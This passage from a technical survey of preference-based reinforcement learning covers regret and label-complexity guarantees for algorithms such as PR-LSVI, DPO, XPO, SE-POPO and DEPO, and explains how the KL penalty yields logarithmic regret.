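*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) shows that regret grows linearly under a more direct reduction, which treats each pair of policies as one choice and uses the comparison between them as the reward. The learner ends up pairing the best policy with the worst, as Saha pointed out for bandits, so its average regret per round approaches half the difference in value between them. The paper instead combines the confidence sets of an optimistic algorithm for ordinary rewards with Pacchiano and colleagues' rule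 for choosing pairs. This gives low regret but again requires searching through all policies.

That search is hard because uncertainty about a trajectory is not the sum of the uncertainties about its steps. With ordinary rewards, an optimistic learner adds a bonus to each rarely tried action, then works backwards from the last step to find the policy with the highest total. With preferences, the learner may know the combined value of taking a shortcut and scraping a wall precisely, but know little about the value of either one alone. Adding a bonus for each would then exaggerate the learner's uncertainty about a trajectory that contains both. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding the policies with the largest uncertainty is known to be intractable even in finite state spaces.

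### Random noise in place of optimism

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) avoids the search by adding random noise to the estimated rewards. A random draw of the reward weights gives every state–action pair an ordinary reward, so the learner can work backwards from the final step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because all steps share the same draw, their errors can cancel along a trajectory, as in the example of the shortcut and the scrape for Dueling Posterior Sampling.

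Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, is for linear Markov decision processes. Each state–action pair has d known features φ(s, a), and both its reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights. The expected value of the next state is then also linear in the features, so the learner can estimate it by least squares. In each round, it does the following:

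1. It estimates the reward weights θ by maximum likelihood from all labels so far.
2. It draws random weights from a normal distribution around this estimate. The distribution is wide in directions that few comparisons have covered.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the value of each action as its randomly drawn reward plus the expected value of the next state. It also adds noise to the latter, and replaces it with the largest possible value where it has too little data.
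4. It runs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state, and the policy from the previous round.
5. It requests a label only if it is uncertain enough which of the two trajectories is better.

In step 5, the learner draws many pairs of reward weight vectors and computes the average absolute change in the trajectories' reward difference from one vector in a pair to the other. It requests a label if this average exceeds a threshold ε. The average is about 1.13 · σ_r · u, where σ_r is the scale of the noise, u = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is the uncertainty from the linear bandit algorithms, and z is the difference between the trajectories' features. The rule is therefore a threshold on u, like the one Ji and colleagues used for prompts.

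Noise can replace optimism because a random draw overestimates the value of the best policy with at least a constant probability, which is often enough for the learner to keep testing policies that may be better than its current one. The proof requires the opponent to be independent of the current round's noise, and the previous round's policy meets this condition. Using that policy as the opponent also keeps regret low, since each policy plays twice, once as the newcomer and once as the opponent. As a practical reason for this choice, Wu and Sun add that once a policy is nearly deterministic, two trajectories from it may be almost identical, so comparing them reveals little.

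The running time is polynomial if the number of actions is finite and the link is logistic. Wu and Sun describe this as the first algorithm for preferences to combine a polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T, even for finite state spaces. Let B be the largest length of the reward weights, and let γ = √(κ + B²). With high probability, up to logarithmic factors,

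- regret ≤ ε√d · T + d³H^(5/2)γ · √T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³
- number of labels ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε².

Regret here is the sum of the two policies' shortfalls.

The powers of d and H make the bound too large to be useful at realistic scales. A finite problem with 20 states and five actions has d = 100. With five steps per episode, the last term alone exceeds 10^21, ignoring constants, while the regret per round can't exceed 10, so the guarantee is trivial for the first 10^20 rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. Under a logistic link, the factor γ also grows exponentially with the reward range, which affects everything except the running time.

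### The trade-off between regret and labels

The threshold ε lets the learner accept more regret in return for fewer labels. If ε = T^(−c) for some c between 0 and ½, regret grows as T^(1−c) and the number of labels as T^(2c). For a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, this gives:

| c | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
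| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

No algorithm can do better in terms of T. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for contextual dueling bandits, and which therefore also covers problems with states. Telling apart two policies that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² labels, and failing to do so may add εT to the regret. A learner with regret of order √T must therefore request on the order of T labels in the worst case.

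The lower bound is compatible with the result of Ji and colleagues, in which the number of labels stays constant as T grows. They assume a fixed minimum gap, while the lower bound allows the gap to shrink as T grows.

For nonlinear problems, Wu and Sun propose a Thompson sampling algorithm, PbTS. It draws transitions and rewards from the learner's current beliefs, as Dueling Posterior Sampling does, but uses the same opponent and query rule as PR-LSVI. The trade-off between regret and labels has the same form, but the bounds on both are averages over the learner's prior beliefs and also depend on eluder dimensions. The main computational difficulty is updating the learner's beliefs over a general function class. Wu and Sun suggest approximating this update by bootstrapping, which others have used successfully for ordinary rewards.

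### Using any solver and asking in batches

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines the two approaches. The learner draws random reward weights as in PR-LSVI, but then passes them to a solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The rewards must still be linear in known features, but the transitions can be of any kind the solver can handle. The regret bound is of order √(κd³T), compared with d³√(κT) for PR-LSVI, so for d = 100 it is a thousand times smaller. A version for pure exploration needs about κd³/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best, compared with the κ²d³/ε² that the paper gives for the interface of Wang and colleagues.

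The comparison with PR-LSVI leaves out the many episodes in which the solver trains its policies, because the regret counts only the two policies that the learner compares in each round. The theory requires the solver to be accurate to 1/√T, and at that accuracy UCBVI-BF would need on the order of H³SA · T episodes in every round. A solver that explores the environment once and can then plan for any reward would avoid this repetition, but according to the paper, the methods used in practice don't work this way.

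A second version of the algorithm updates its reward estimate only about d log T times and collects pairs of trajectories between updates. At each update, it repeatedly picks the collected pair that would most increase the determinant of V, and stops when the determinant is as large as if annotators had labelled every collected pair once. Annotators can then judge the selected pairs in parallel, which makes their work easier.

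The paper tests these algorithms on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, one of the simplest control tasks, with labels generated from the task's built-in reward rather than by human annotators. All versions did about as well as an ordinary algorithm that saw the true reward, and the one that selected its pairs did best with far fewer labels. The worst-case bound of T labels for √T regret still applies, but this problem was evidently much easier than the worst case.

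### Kernel-based problems

All these efficient algorithms assume that a short list of suitable features is given. Kernel methods replace the list with a kernel, a similarity function between state–action pairs that corresponds to infinitely many features of decreasing importance. Pavlovic and colleagues extend randomised exploration to this setting. They assume that each state–action pair is a point in n dimensions and that the reward and transition functions are smooth in the sense of a known kernel from the Matérn family, whose parameter ν is larger for smoother functions. Each pair of trajectories receives one label, which follows the Bradley–Terry model.

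The PROSTO algorithm estimates the reward by logistic regression with a penalty on complicated functions. It then adds a random noise function, which takes large values where the data are uninformative, and computes a policy by working backwards from the last step. It adds noise and computes a policy twice, with independent noise each time, to get the two policies for the next comparison.

The main difficulty is the number of possible value functions. In the linear case, the logarithm of the covering number hardly changes as the learner collects data, but here it can grow as a power of the number of episodes K. Stronger penalties keep the estimates simple but also bias them, so Pavlovic and colleagues choose the penalties to balance the two effects. With p = 2ν/n + 1, they prove that the regret is at most of order

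κ · max(H^(5/2) · K^(1 − (p−1)²/(2p(p+1))), H³ · K^(1 − (p−1)/(2(p+1)))),

up to logarithmic factors. The exponents are below 1 for every Matérn kernel, so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

The average regret may fall extremely slowly. For p = 2, which means ν = 1.5 in three dimensions, the regret grows as K^0.92. Halving the average regret then takes about 4,000 times as many episodes. The exponent approaches one half only for very smooth functions.

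The running time is also polynomial in K, but of a high degree. If ν is at least 1, the learner draws the random function by evaluating it on a grid of about K^(2n) points, which takes about K^(6n) operations. With three dimensions and a thousand episodes, this is 10^54 operations. Pavlovic and colleagues point out that the only earlier algorithm with such a regret guarantee for all Matérn kernels, which learns from ordinary rewards, may need time exponential in a power of K. In their small simulations with three dimensions, PROSTO's average regret fell steadily as the number of episodes grew.

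Whether a better regret bound is possible remains open. The best methods for kernel bandits divide the space into small regions and learn each one separately. But when transitions are random, the learner can't know in advance which regions a trajectory will cross, and it can't tell from a label on the whole trajectory which region was responsible for it.

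## Exploration with a language model as the policy

A language model is easier to train than a delivery robot in that the learner only has to learn the reward, not the transitions. If each token counts as an action, the state is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far, and choosing a token appends it to the text. The transitions are therefore known and deterministic.

Exploration is harder when the policy is a language model. Most optimistic algorithms so far keep a confidence set, either through a matrix V with one row and one column per feature or as the collection of all functions that fit the labels. With one feature per parameter, V would have about 5 · 10^19 entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Storing that matrix is impractical, and so is searching through all parameter settings that fit the labels.

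### A main agent and an enhancer

Xiong and colleagues took a first step by combining the KL-penalised objective with a reward that is linear in d known features. Their learner collects comparisons in batches, with responses supplied by two policies. The main agent maximises the penalised objective under the current maximum likelihood estimate of the reward. The enhancer is the policy whose difference in reward from the main agent is most uncertain, as measured by √(zᵀV⁻¹z). The learner considers only enhancers whose KL divergence from the main agent, multiplied by β, is no larger than this uncertainty. The optimal policy meets this condition with high probability, so the excluded policies are not worth testing. The guarantee covers only the main agent's losses, so the enhancer is free to give poor responses.

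Computing the enhancer exactly is impractical for a real language model, so in their experiments Xiong and colleagues replaced it with variants of the main agent. They trained the main agent by direct preference optimization (DPO) after each batch. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-SFT, they reached a win rate of 34.79 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. This was better than many larger models, but the result supports collecting labels in rounds more than it supports the rule that defines the enhancer.

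### A reward model inside the policy

DPO makes a separate reward model unnecessary. It starts from the earlier identity for the policy π that maximises the penalised objective,

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. Write r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the policy's implied reward. Then

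r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′).

Under Bradley–Terry, the labels depend only on such differences. Substituting the implied reward into the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss,

L(π) = −Σ log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)).

The learner can compute this loss from the probabilities that the two models give to the responses in the data, and reduce it by ordinary gradient descent on the policy.

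In the earlier example with β = 1, the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the optimal policy gives them with probabilities 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279. The implied rewards are the logarithms of the optimal policy's probabilities divided by the reference model's, which are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Each is the true reward (2, 1 or 0) minus log Z = 0.77, so the differences between the implied rewards equal the differences between the true rewards.

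*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method, with almost no tuning, did about as well as or better than existing methods, including those that fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning. The paper leaves open how well the trained policy generalises to responses unlike those in the data.

The same loss works token by token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that minimising this loss implicitly reduces Bellman errors, which value-based algorithms reduce explicitly. Their argument requires deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the formula for the reward no longer holds for every trajectory, so DPO would need changes to train, for example, a robot on a slippery floor.

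### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

In each round, online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a label and minimises the DPO loss on all labels so far. It explores only through the randomness of the policy, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration. They prove that this can fail even with only two possible responses.

Suppose response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and β = 0.01. The reference model gives A with probability e^(−12.5), or about once in 270,000 responses. The optimal policy almost always gives A, because the reward gain of 1 is much larger than the penalty of 0.01 · 12.5 = 0.125. But online DPO starts from the reference model and nearly always draws B twice. A duel between two copies of B adds the same amount to the loss of every policy, so it doesn't change the learner's policy. On average, about 134,000 rounds pass before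 A first appears.

The general result is that for every β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. At β = 0.01 this is 134,000 rounds, and at β = 0.005 it is 36 billion. Such small values of β are realistic, since Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for OpenAI's InstructGPT. The result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proof that greedy sampling without a bonus has low regret, because their bound grows exponentially in 1/β.

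### One added term

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, makes two changes to Online DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. A prompt x arrives, and the learner draws a response y from its current policy and a response ỹ from the reference model.
2. An annotator says which response is better.
3. The learner computes the policy that minimises L(π) + α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over all reference responses so far.

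Step 3 adds only a sum, weighted by α, to the DPO loss. This sum lowers the probability of responses that the reference model has given, which raises the probability of others. In the example with A and B, the data contain only B at first, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy and the added term alone determines the next policy. That policy favours A, and the learner soon compares A with B. A wins 73 percent of these duels, so the DPO loss soon raises the probability of A as well. If A were a poor response, its defeats would eventually outweigh the added term.

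The term also amounts to optimism in the usual sense. The highest value that the penalised objective can reach for a prompt is β log Z(x). For a reference response ỹ, the formula for the reward gives

β log Z(x) = r(x,ỹ) + β log π_ref(ỹ|x) − β log π(ỹ|x).

The first two terms on the right do not depend on the learner's policy, so a lower π(ỹ|x) corresponds to a reward function that allows a higher value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the added term selects the one whose reward function allows the highest value, and the learner doesn't need to construct a confidence set.

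### Coverability and the guarantee

The proof starts from an exact formula for the shortfall of a policy π. Leaving out the prompt, and with y drawn from π and ỹ from the reference model,

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · E[log π(ỹ) − log π⋆(ỹ)] + E[(r̂(y) − r(y)) − (r̂(ỹ) − r(ỹ))].

The added term keeps the first expectation small. The second expectation is the error in the implied reward difference between a response from the policy and one from the reference model. The DPO loss keeps this error small on past pairs, but the new policy may generate responses that earlier policies never generated.

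Coverability limits how often this can happen. The definition is the one Chen, Jia and colleagues use, with whole responses in place of state–action pairs. A single distribution must give every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy gives it. In the example, C is at most 2 however rarely the reference model gives A, because the uniform distribution gives both responses probability one half.

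The theorem assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimal policy, that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that implied rewards are never larger than V_max in absolute value. For a suitable α, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best of the policies that XPO computes in T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most, up to constants,

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

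This bound has no factor of e^(1/β), unlike the number of rounds that Online DPO may need. But C is 10^511 if the class contains, for each of the 10^511 possible hundred-token responses, a policy that always gives that response. C can be small only if the policies resemble one another or spread their probability over many responses.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum in step 3. The added term makes this minimization non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as β shrinks, which is also when deliberate exploration is most useful.

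Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds of large batches, with a preference model in place of annotators. Its final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4 percent, compared with 27.3 for iterative DPO. It also scored higher than iterative DPO on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard (27.2 against 24.9) and on GSM8K's school mathematics problems (76.0 against 72.9). They warn that retraining with another random seed can change the chat results by 3 to 4 points, so the chat gains could be due to chance.

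### The cost of a large reward range

For large reward ranges, the factor e^(2R_max) in the guarantee is about as large as the factor 1/α² for the interface of Wang and colleagues. Such ranges are realistic because, when a question has a single correct answer, people may prefer it to a wrong one almost every time. A range of 5 corresponds to a preference probability of 99.3 percent. Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R_max an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

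*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this scaling instead to the choice of opponent. Suppose the reference model's usual response has reward 0, and two better responses have rewards 9 and 10. Against the reference response, the response with reward 9 loses about one duel in 8,100 and the one with reward 10 loses about one in 22,000, so the learner needs tens of thousands of duels to tell them apart. When the two duel each other, the better one wins 73 percent of the time, so a few dozen duels are enough. XPO always uses the reference model as the opponent, so it relies on the uninformative comparisons.

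Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent gradually:

1. The first opponent, which they call the sampler, is the reference model.
2. For T rounds, the current policy duels the sampler. After each round, the learner updates the policy with the DPO loss and a bonus for its predicted probability of beating the sampler.
3. One of these T policies, chosen at random, becomes the next sampler.
4. After about R_max such intervals, the learner outputs the last policy.

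Within an interval, the analysis uses preference regret, which measures how much less often the policy beats the sampler than the best response would. This avoids dividing by the slope of the link function. Low preference regret against a weak sampler guarantees that the policy improves on the sampler, but not that its reward is nearly optimal. For example, suppose the best response beats the sampler's response 99 percent of the time and the policy's response beats it 94 percent of the time, a regret of 5 percentage points. The policy's reward then exceeds the sampler's by log(0.94/0.06), or about 2.8.

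Eventually the sampler is good enough for a more precise argument. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win probability. Converting a preference bound into a reward bound then multiplies it by a factor proportional to R_max rather than exponential in R_max.

With d features and a finite class 𝓡 of reward functions, SE-POPO needs about d · R_max^7 · log(|𝓡|/δ)/ε² comparisons to find a policy within ε of the highest expected reward. The table shows how the number of comparisons in the two guarantees grows with the reward range, ignoring constants and setting V_max = R_max for XPO.

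| Reward range | Best response beats worst | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 220 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5 · 10^10 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 9 · 10^19 | 10^7 |

Part of the improvement may come from the main theorem's assumption that preference probabilities are linear in d known features of the two responses. A logistic function of a linear reward is not linear in the reward's features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes through a general measure of complexity, but for a logistic link such a measure may grow with the reward range, as the known bound on the eluder dimension does in the analysis of PbOP. The main theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so the penalty almost disappears in long runs.

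The bonus in step 2 requires fresh samples from the policy during training, and Chen and colleagues found this sampling too slow. They dropped the policy's own response from the bonus and kept only a term that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO does. They prove that this simplification has little effect when β is small.

After three rounds of training on a Llama 3 model of the same size, SE-POPO had a win rate of 40.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for iterative DPO. The win rates were closer on held-out prompts, at 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4 percent, when responses were judged by the preference model used in training. SE-POPO and XPO also wrote slightly longer responses than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus, because lowering the probability of past responses favours longer ones.

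Another experiment used iterative DPO to test the choice of opponent. When both responses came from the current policy, the final model beat the starting model 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent when one response came from the reference model. The average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63, respectively (the published table appears to swap these two numbers).

### Comparisons that leave the important differences uncertain

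Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan show this for VPO, which appeared at about the same time as XPO. VPO measures rewards relative to a fixed calibration policy but compares two responses from the current policy.

Suppose A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and the reference model gives all three equally often. The calibration policy always gives A. With probability 4/9, the first duel doesn't include A, so the learner can't tell how B and C compare with A. The optimistic estimate then puts at least one of them above A by the full reward range r_max. The next policy gives A with probability at most e^(−r_max/β), so the next duel is almost certainly between B and C again, which leaves their difference from A unknown. With probability at least 0.16, the policy remains at least ½ below the optimum for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds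 for r_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

The second example applies to XPO and a similar algorithm, SELM, which both use the reference model as the opponent. Let A, B and C have rewards 10, 8 and 0, and suppose the reference model gives A and B only once each in 10,000 responses. Nearly every duel is then against C, which nearly always loses. These duels show that A and B are good but not which is better, so the learner gives them equally often. When β is small, it falls about one unit of reward short per round. The formal bound is weaker. With probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. Still, the bound shows that the slow learning comes from the algorithm and not just from the proof.

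Li and Yan instead measure optimism relative to the current policy. The learner searches for a reward function that fits the labels and allows the largest improvement over this policy. It then computes the optimal policy for that reward function and compares a response from this new policy with one from the current policy. Each duel therefore tests the predicted improvement. Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI also pairs each new policy with the previous one.

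The regret of this rule grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the reward range, the number of responses and log T. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1. If the reference model can be up to κ times less likely to give a strongly preferred response than a worse one, the bound gains a factor of κ^β, which is only 1.15 for κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.01. XPO and VPO have regret bounds of order √T, but with exponential factors. Li and Yan conjecture that without these factors, regret must grow faster than √T.

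The result covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses. Its bound is polynomial in the number of responses, so it isn't useful when there are 10^511 of them. Li and Yan report no experiments. The rule for choosing opponents could still be useful for language models, but the guarantee doesn't yet extend to them.

### Bonuses that favour familiar responses

A common starting point is to choose the reward function that best fits the labels, with a bonus for allowing a high value of the penalised objective. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that this bonus has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty.

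Any reward function is the sum of a policy's implied reward r̂(x,y) and a constant c(x) for each prompt. Comparisons can't determine c(x), because the fit to the labels depends only on r̂. The highest possible value of the objective is exactly c(x), so the learner can increase a bonus based on that value by raising c(x) without changing the policy.

With some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration. If the penalty is the forward divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π), the bonus rewards a high average of log π(ỹ|x) over reference responses. This is XPO's added term with the opposite sign, so it pulls the policy back towards responses the reference model already produces.

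XPO avoids the problem because it measures rewards relative to reference responses, which fixes the constant. Li and colleagues accept that the term XPO uses in practice is optimistic by their definition, so their criticism applies to the general formula that several papers start from, but not to XPO's loss.

The General Exploratory Bonus makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model, to cancel the pull of the penalty. For the KL penalty, the bonus is the average of u − 1 over responses ỹ from the reference model, where u is a positive function that decreases as π(ỹ|x) rises. Choosing u = 1 − log π(ỹ|x) gives XPO's term, and other choices include 2 − π(ỹ|x) and 1/π(ỹ|x). The same construction works for other penalties, including the forward divergence.

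Li and colleagues compared three versions of the bonus with earlier methods in three rounds of training. With the KL penalty, the win rates on held-out prompts were:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| XPO | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| SELM | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 74.3–75.0% | 79.7–81.0% |

The new bonuses did best overall, but the differences are small, and neither XPO nor SELM beat DPO on both models.

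A second experiment made exploration more important by training only on hard mathematics problems. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that the model Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left 12,000, and used a program to check the answers. With 16 attempts per test problem, the new bonuses raised the success rate from 57.8 percent with DPO to between 64.6 and 65.8 percent on OlympiadBench, and from 23.2 to between 28.2 and 29.5 percent on the 2025 AIME competition. These gains are larger than those on chat benchmarks, as one would expect if good answers are rare under the reference model. However, the experiment did not include XPO, so it is stronger evidence for exploration bonuses in general than for the new ones in particular.

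### A bonus that depends on the data

XPO and the General Exploratory Bonus count a response as unexplored if the reference model rarely produces it, even if annotators have already judged many similar responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) returns to computing uncertainty explicitly, as the linear algorithms do. Its method, DEPO, averages the last-layer outputs of a frozen language model over the tokens of a response and compresses the average to 512 features. The matrix V therefore has only about 262,000 entries and takes little memory to store and little compute to update.

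DEPO changes SE-POPO's bonus by adding a multiple of the usual uncertainty √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ) to the implied reward difference inside it. Here ψ is the difference between two responses' features. A policy therefore gets a larger bonus for responses that differ from the sampler's in ways that past duels have not covered.

The guarantee is weaker than SE-POPO's in one respect. Zhang and colleagues assume linear rewards instead of linear preferences, and their bound on preference regret again contains a factor exponential in the reward scale S. Without further assumptions, the exploration term of the bound is of order e^(O(S)) · d√T.

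They also give a bound for diverse data, in which the expected squared component along every direction of the feature space is at least γ in each duel. The leading term becomes e^(O(S)) · √(dT/γ). Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this is no smaller than the old term, so the bound does not show that diverse data help, although they present it as an improvement. Since ψ has length at most 1, γ can't exceed 1/d. The two terms are equal at γ = 1/d, and the new one is larger for smaller γ.

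Unlike the theory, the practical version computes the bonus only for past pairs, to avoid drawing fresh samples. The uncertainty of these pairs does not depend on the policy, so it only changes how strongly each pair affects training, and it can weaken the effect of an uncertain pair instead of strengthening it. The printed formula also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, although the derivation requires lowering it. This may be a misprint.

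In experiments with nearly the same set-up as those of Chen and colleagues, DEPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.6 percent, compared with 40.1 percent for SE-POPO. On held-out prompts, the win rates were 74.1 and 73.2 percent, each with a reported variation of about half a point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to broader coverage of the feature space, but their measurements of coverage contradict each other. They report that ten directions account for 59 percent of the variation in DEPO's data, which implies an effective dimension of at most 29, yet they give the effective dimension as 81 percent of the total.

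Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on problems from LiveCodeBench, where the program that passed more tests won the duel. DEPO solved 62.5 percent of the easy problems, 18.8 percent of the medium ones and 9.7 percent of the hard ones. The best of the other methods, XPO, solved 58.4, 15.2 and 9.4 percent. DEPO's advantage almost disappears on the hard problems, where good answers are rarest and exploration should matter most.

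## How the penalty for leaving the reference model speeds up learning

The KL penalty makes learning easier, because small mistakes lower the penalised objective much less than they would lower the reward alone. Most of the guarantees so far don't use this and treat the penalty only as part of the objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* points out that earlier proofs for the penalised objective borrowed the methods of ordinary bandit theory, and so required about 1/ε² labels to find a policy within ε of the best, as many as without a penalty. Below, rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

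### Why a small error costs its square

Suppose response A's reward exceeds B's by Δ, and the reference model gives both equally often. The learner wrongly estimates that B is better by Δ. Without a penalty, it gives B and loses Δ in every round.

With the penalty, the optimal policy gives A with probability σ(Δ/β), while the learner gives A with probability σ(−Δ/β). By the earlier formula for the penalised objective, the learner's shortfall is β times the KL divergence of its policy from the optimal one. For these two policies it equals exactly

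Δ · tanh(Δ/(2β)).

Since tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and close to 1 when x is large, the shortfall is about Δ²/(2β) when Δ is much smaller than β, and about Δ when Δ is much larger than β.

| Δ | Loss without penalty | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0046 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

At β = 1, reducing the error tenfold reduces the resulting regret a hundredfold. At β = 0.01, regret falls this quickly only once the error is well below 0.01.

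The penalty speeds up learning because it makes small estimation errors less harmful. Without it, the best policy jumps from always choosing B to always choosing A as the estimated difference between them passes zero. With it, the best policy changes smoothly, so a small estimation error moves the policy only slightly away from the optimum, which lowers the objective very little.

Wu and colleagues give a proof for any number of responses, which follows the one in *Sharp Analysis*. If the learner uses the optimal policy for an estimated reward r̂, its shortfall is at most

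(1/β) · E[(r̂ − r)²].

The average is over responses from an intermediate policy, which is optimal for some mixture of r̂ and the true reward r. The proof gives a slightly tighter bound, because it also subtracts the square of the average error. An error that raises all rewards for a prompt equally therefore adds nothing to the bound. This helps because comparisons can't reveal such an error.

### From √T to log T

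After t informative labels, the error in an estimated reward difference is about 1/√t. Without a penalty, the regret in round t is then also about 1/√t, which adds up to about 2√T over T rounds. With a penalty of weight β, the regret in round t is about 1/(βt), and the total is about (log T)/β. For β = 1 and 10,000 rounds, these totals are about 200 and 10, ignoring constants.

The "informative" requirement is hard to meet because the estimate has to be accurate on the intermediate policy's responses, and the learner has never sampled from that policy.

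*Sharp Analysis* solves this by assuming that the reference model has good coverage. Let D² be the largest possible ratio between the squared difference of two candidate reward functions on a single response and their average squared difference on the reference model's responses. The learner first samples from the reference model and then from the policy it has fitted to those data. With N the covering number of the reward class, it needs about

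max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log N

labels, for numerical ratings and for comparisons. Poor coverage thus adds a fixed initial cost instead of multiplying the cost of every further gain in accuracy. For D² = 100 and β = 0.1, the initial cost is 10,000 · log N, and the other term exceeds it only when ε is below 0.001. The paper also proves that for numerical ratings no algorithm can always manage with fewer than about the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε². The penalty therefore saves labels only if the target accuracy ε is finer than β.

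Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by using optimism. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, so that with high probability the estimate is nowhere below the true reward. They show that the learner can then average the squared error over its own policy instead of the intermediate one, and it does collect data from its own policy. The regret is of order

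(1/β) · d · log N · log T,

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class. This was the first logarithmic bound for the online problem without a coverage assumption. They prove a similar bound for problems with several steps, with an additional factor of H². Their learner sees numerical rewards, but they expect the results to extend readily to preferences.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues showed that the learner does not need the bonus. In their algorithm, described at the start, the reference model supplies one response in every duel.

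The proof relies on a limit that the penalty imposes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward function gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. The reference model therefore already tries, if only rarely, everything that a good policy might give. The regret is of order

e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound has the same form for general preferences, where the target is a regularised Nash equilibrium and the best earlier bound was of order √T. The exponential is the price of using the reference model's data to judge another policy.

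In simulations with six options, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic methods, but its regret grew at a very similar rate. The simulations used β = 1, which makes e^(1/β) only 2.7, so they don't show how greedy sampling performs under a weak penalty.

Other penalties have the same effect. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a squared-error bound for every strongly convex penalty, which means one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Their preference model uses d features per response and allows cycles. For greedy sampling, they bound the regret by the smaller of

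(1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)²/C_min and d² · √(T/C_min),

up to logarithmic factors. There is no exponential factor, but the proof assumes that the features provide good coverage, as measured by C_min.

A further result removes the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the fact that the candidate policies resemble not only the reference model but also one another. A response that the new policy gives often can't have been too rare under the earlier policies. The learner's average squared error on past data is about (log N)/t, so its error on new responses is at most about e^(2/β) times as large. This gives regret of order

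(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

The corresponding bound for optimism has the eluder dimension in place of e^(2/β). For a reward with 4,096 linear features, greedy sampling therefore has the smaller bound only if β is above about 0.24. These are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that one algorithm is better.

### When the logarithmic rate begins

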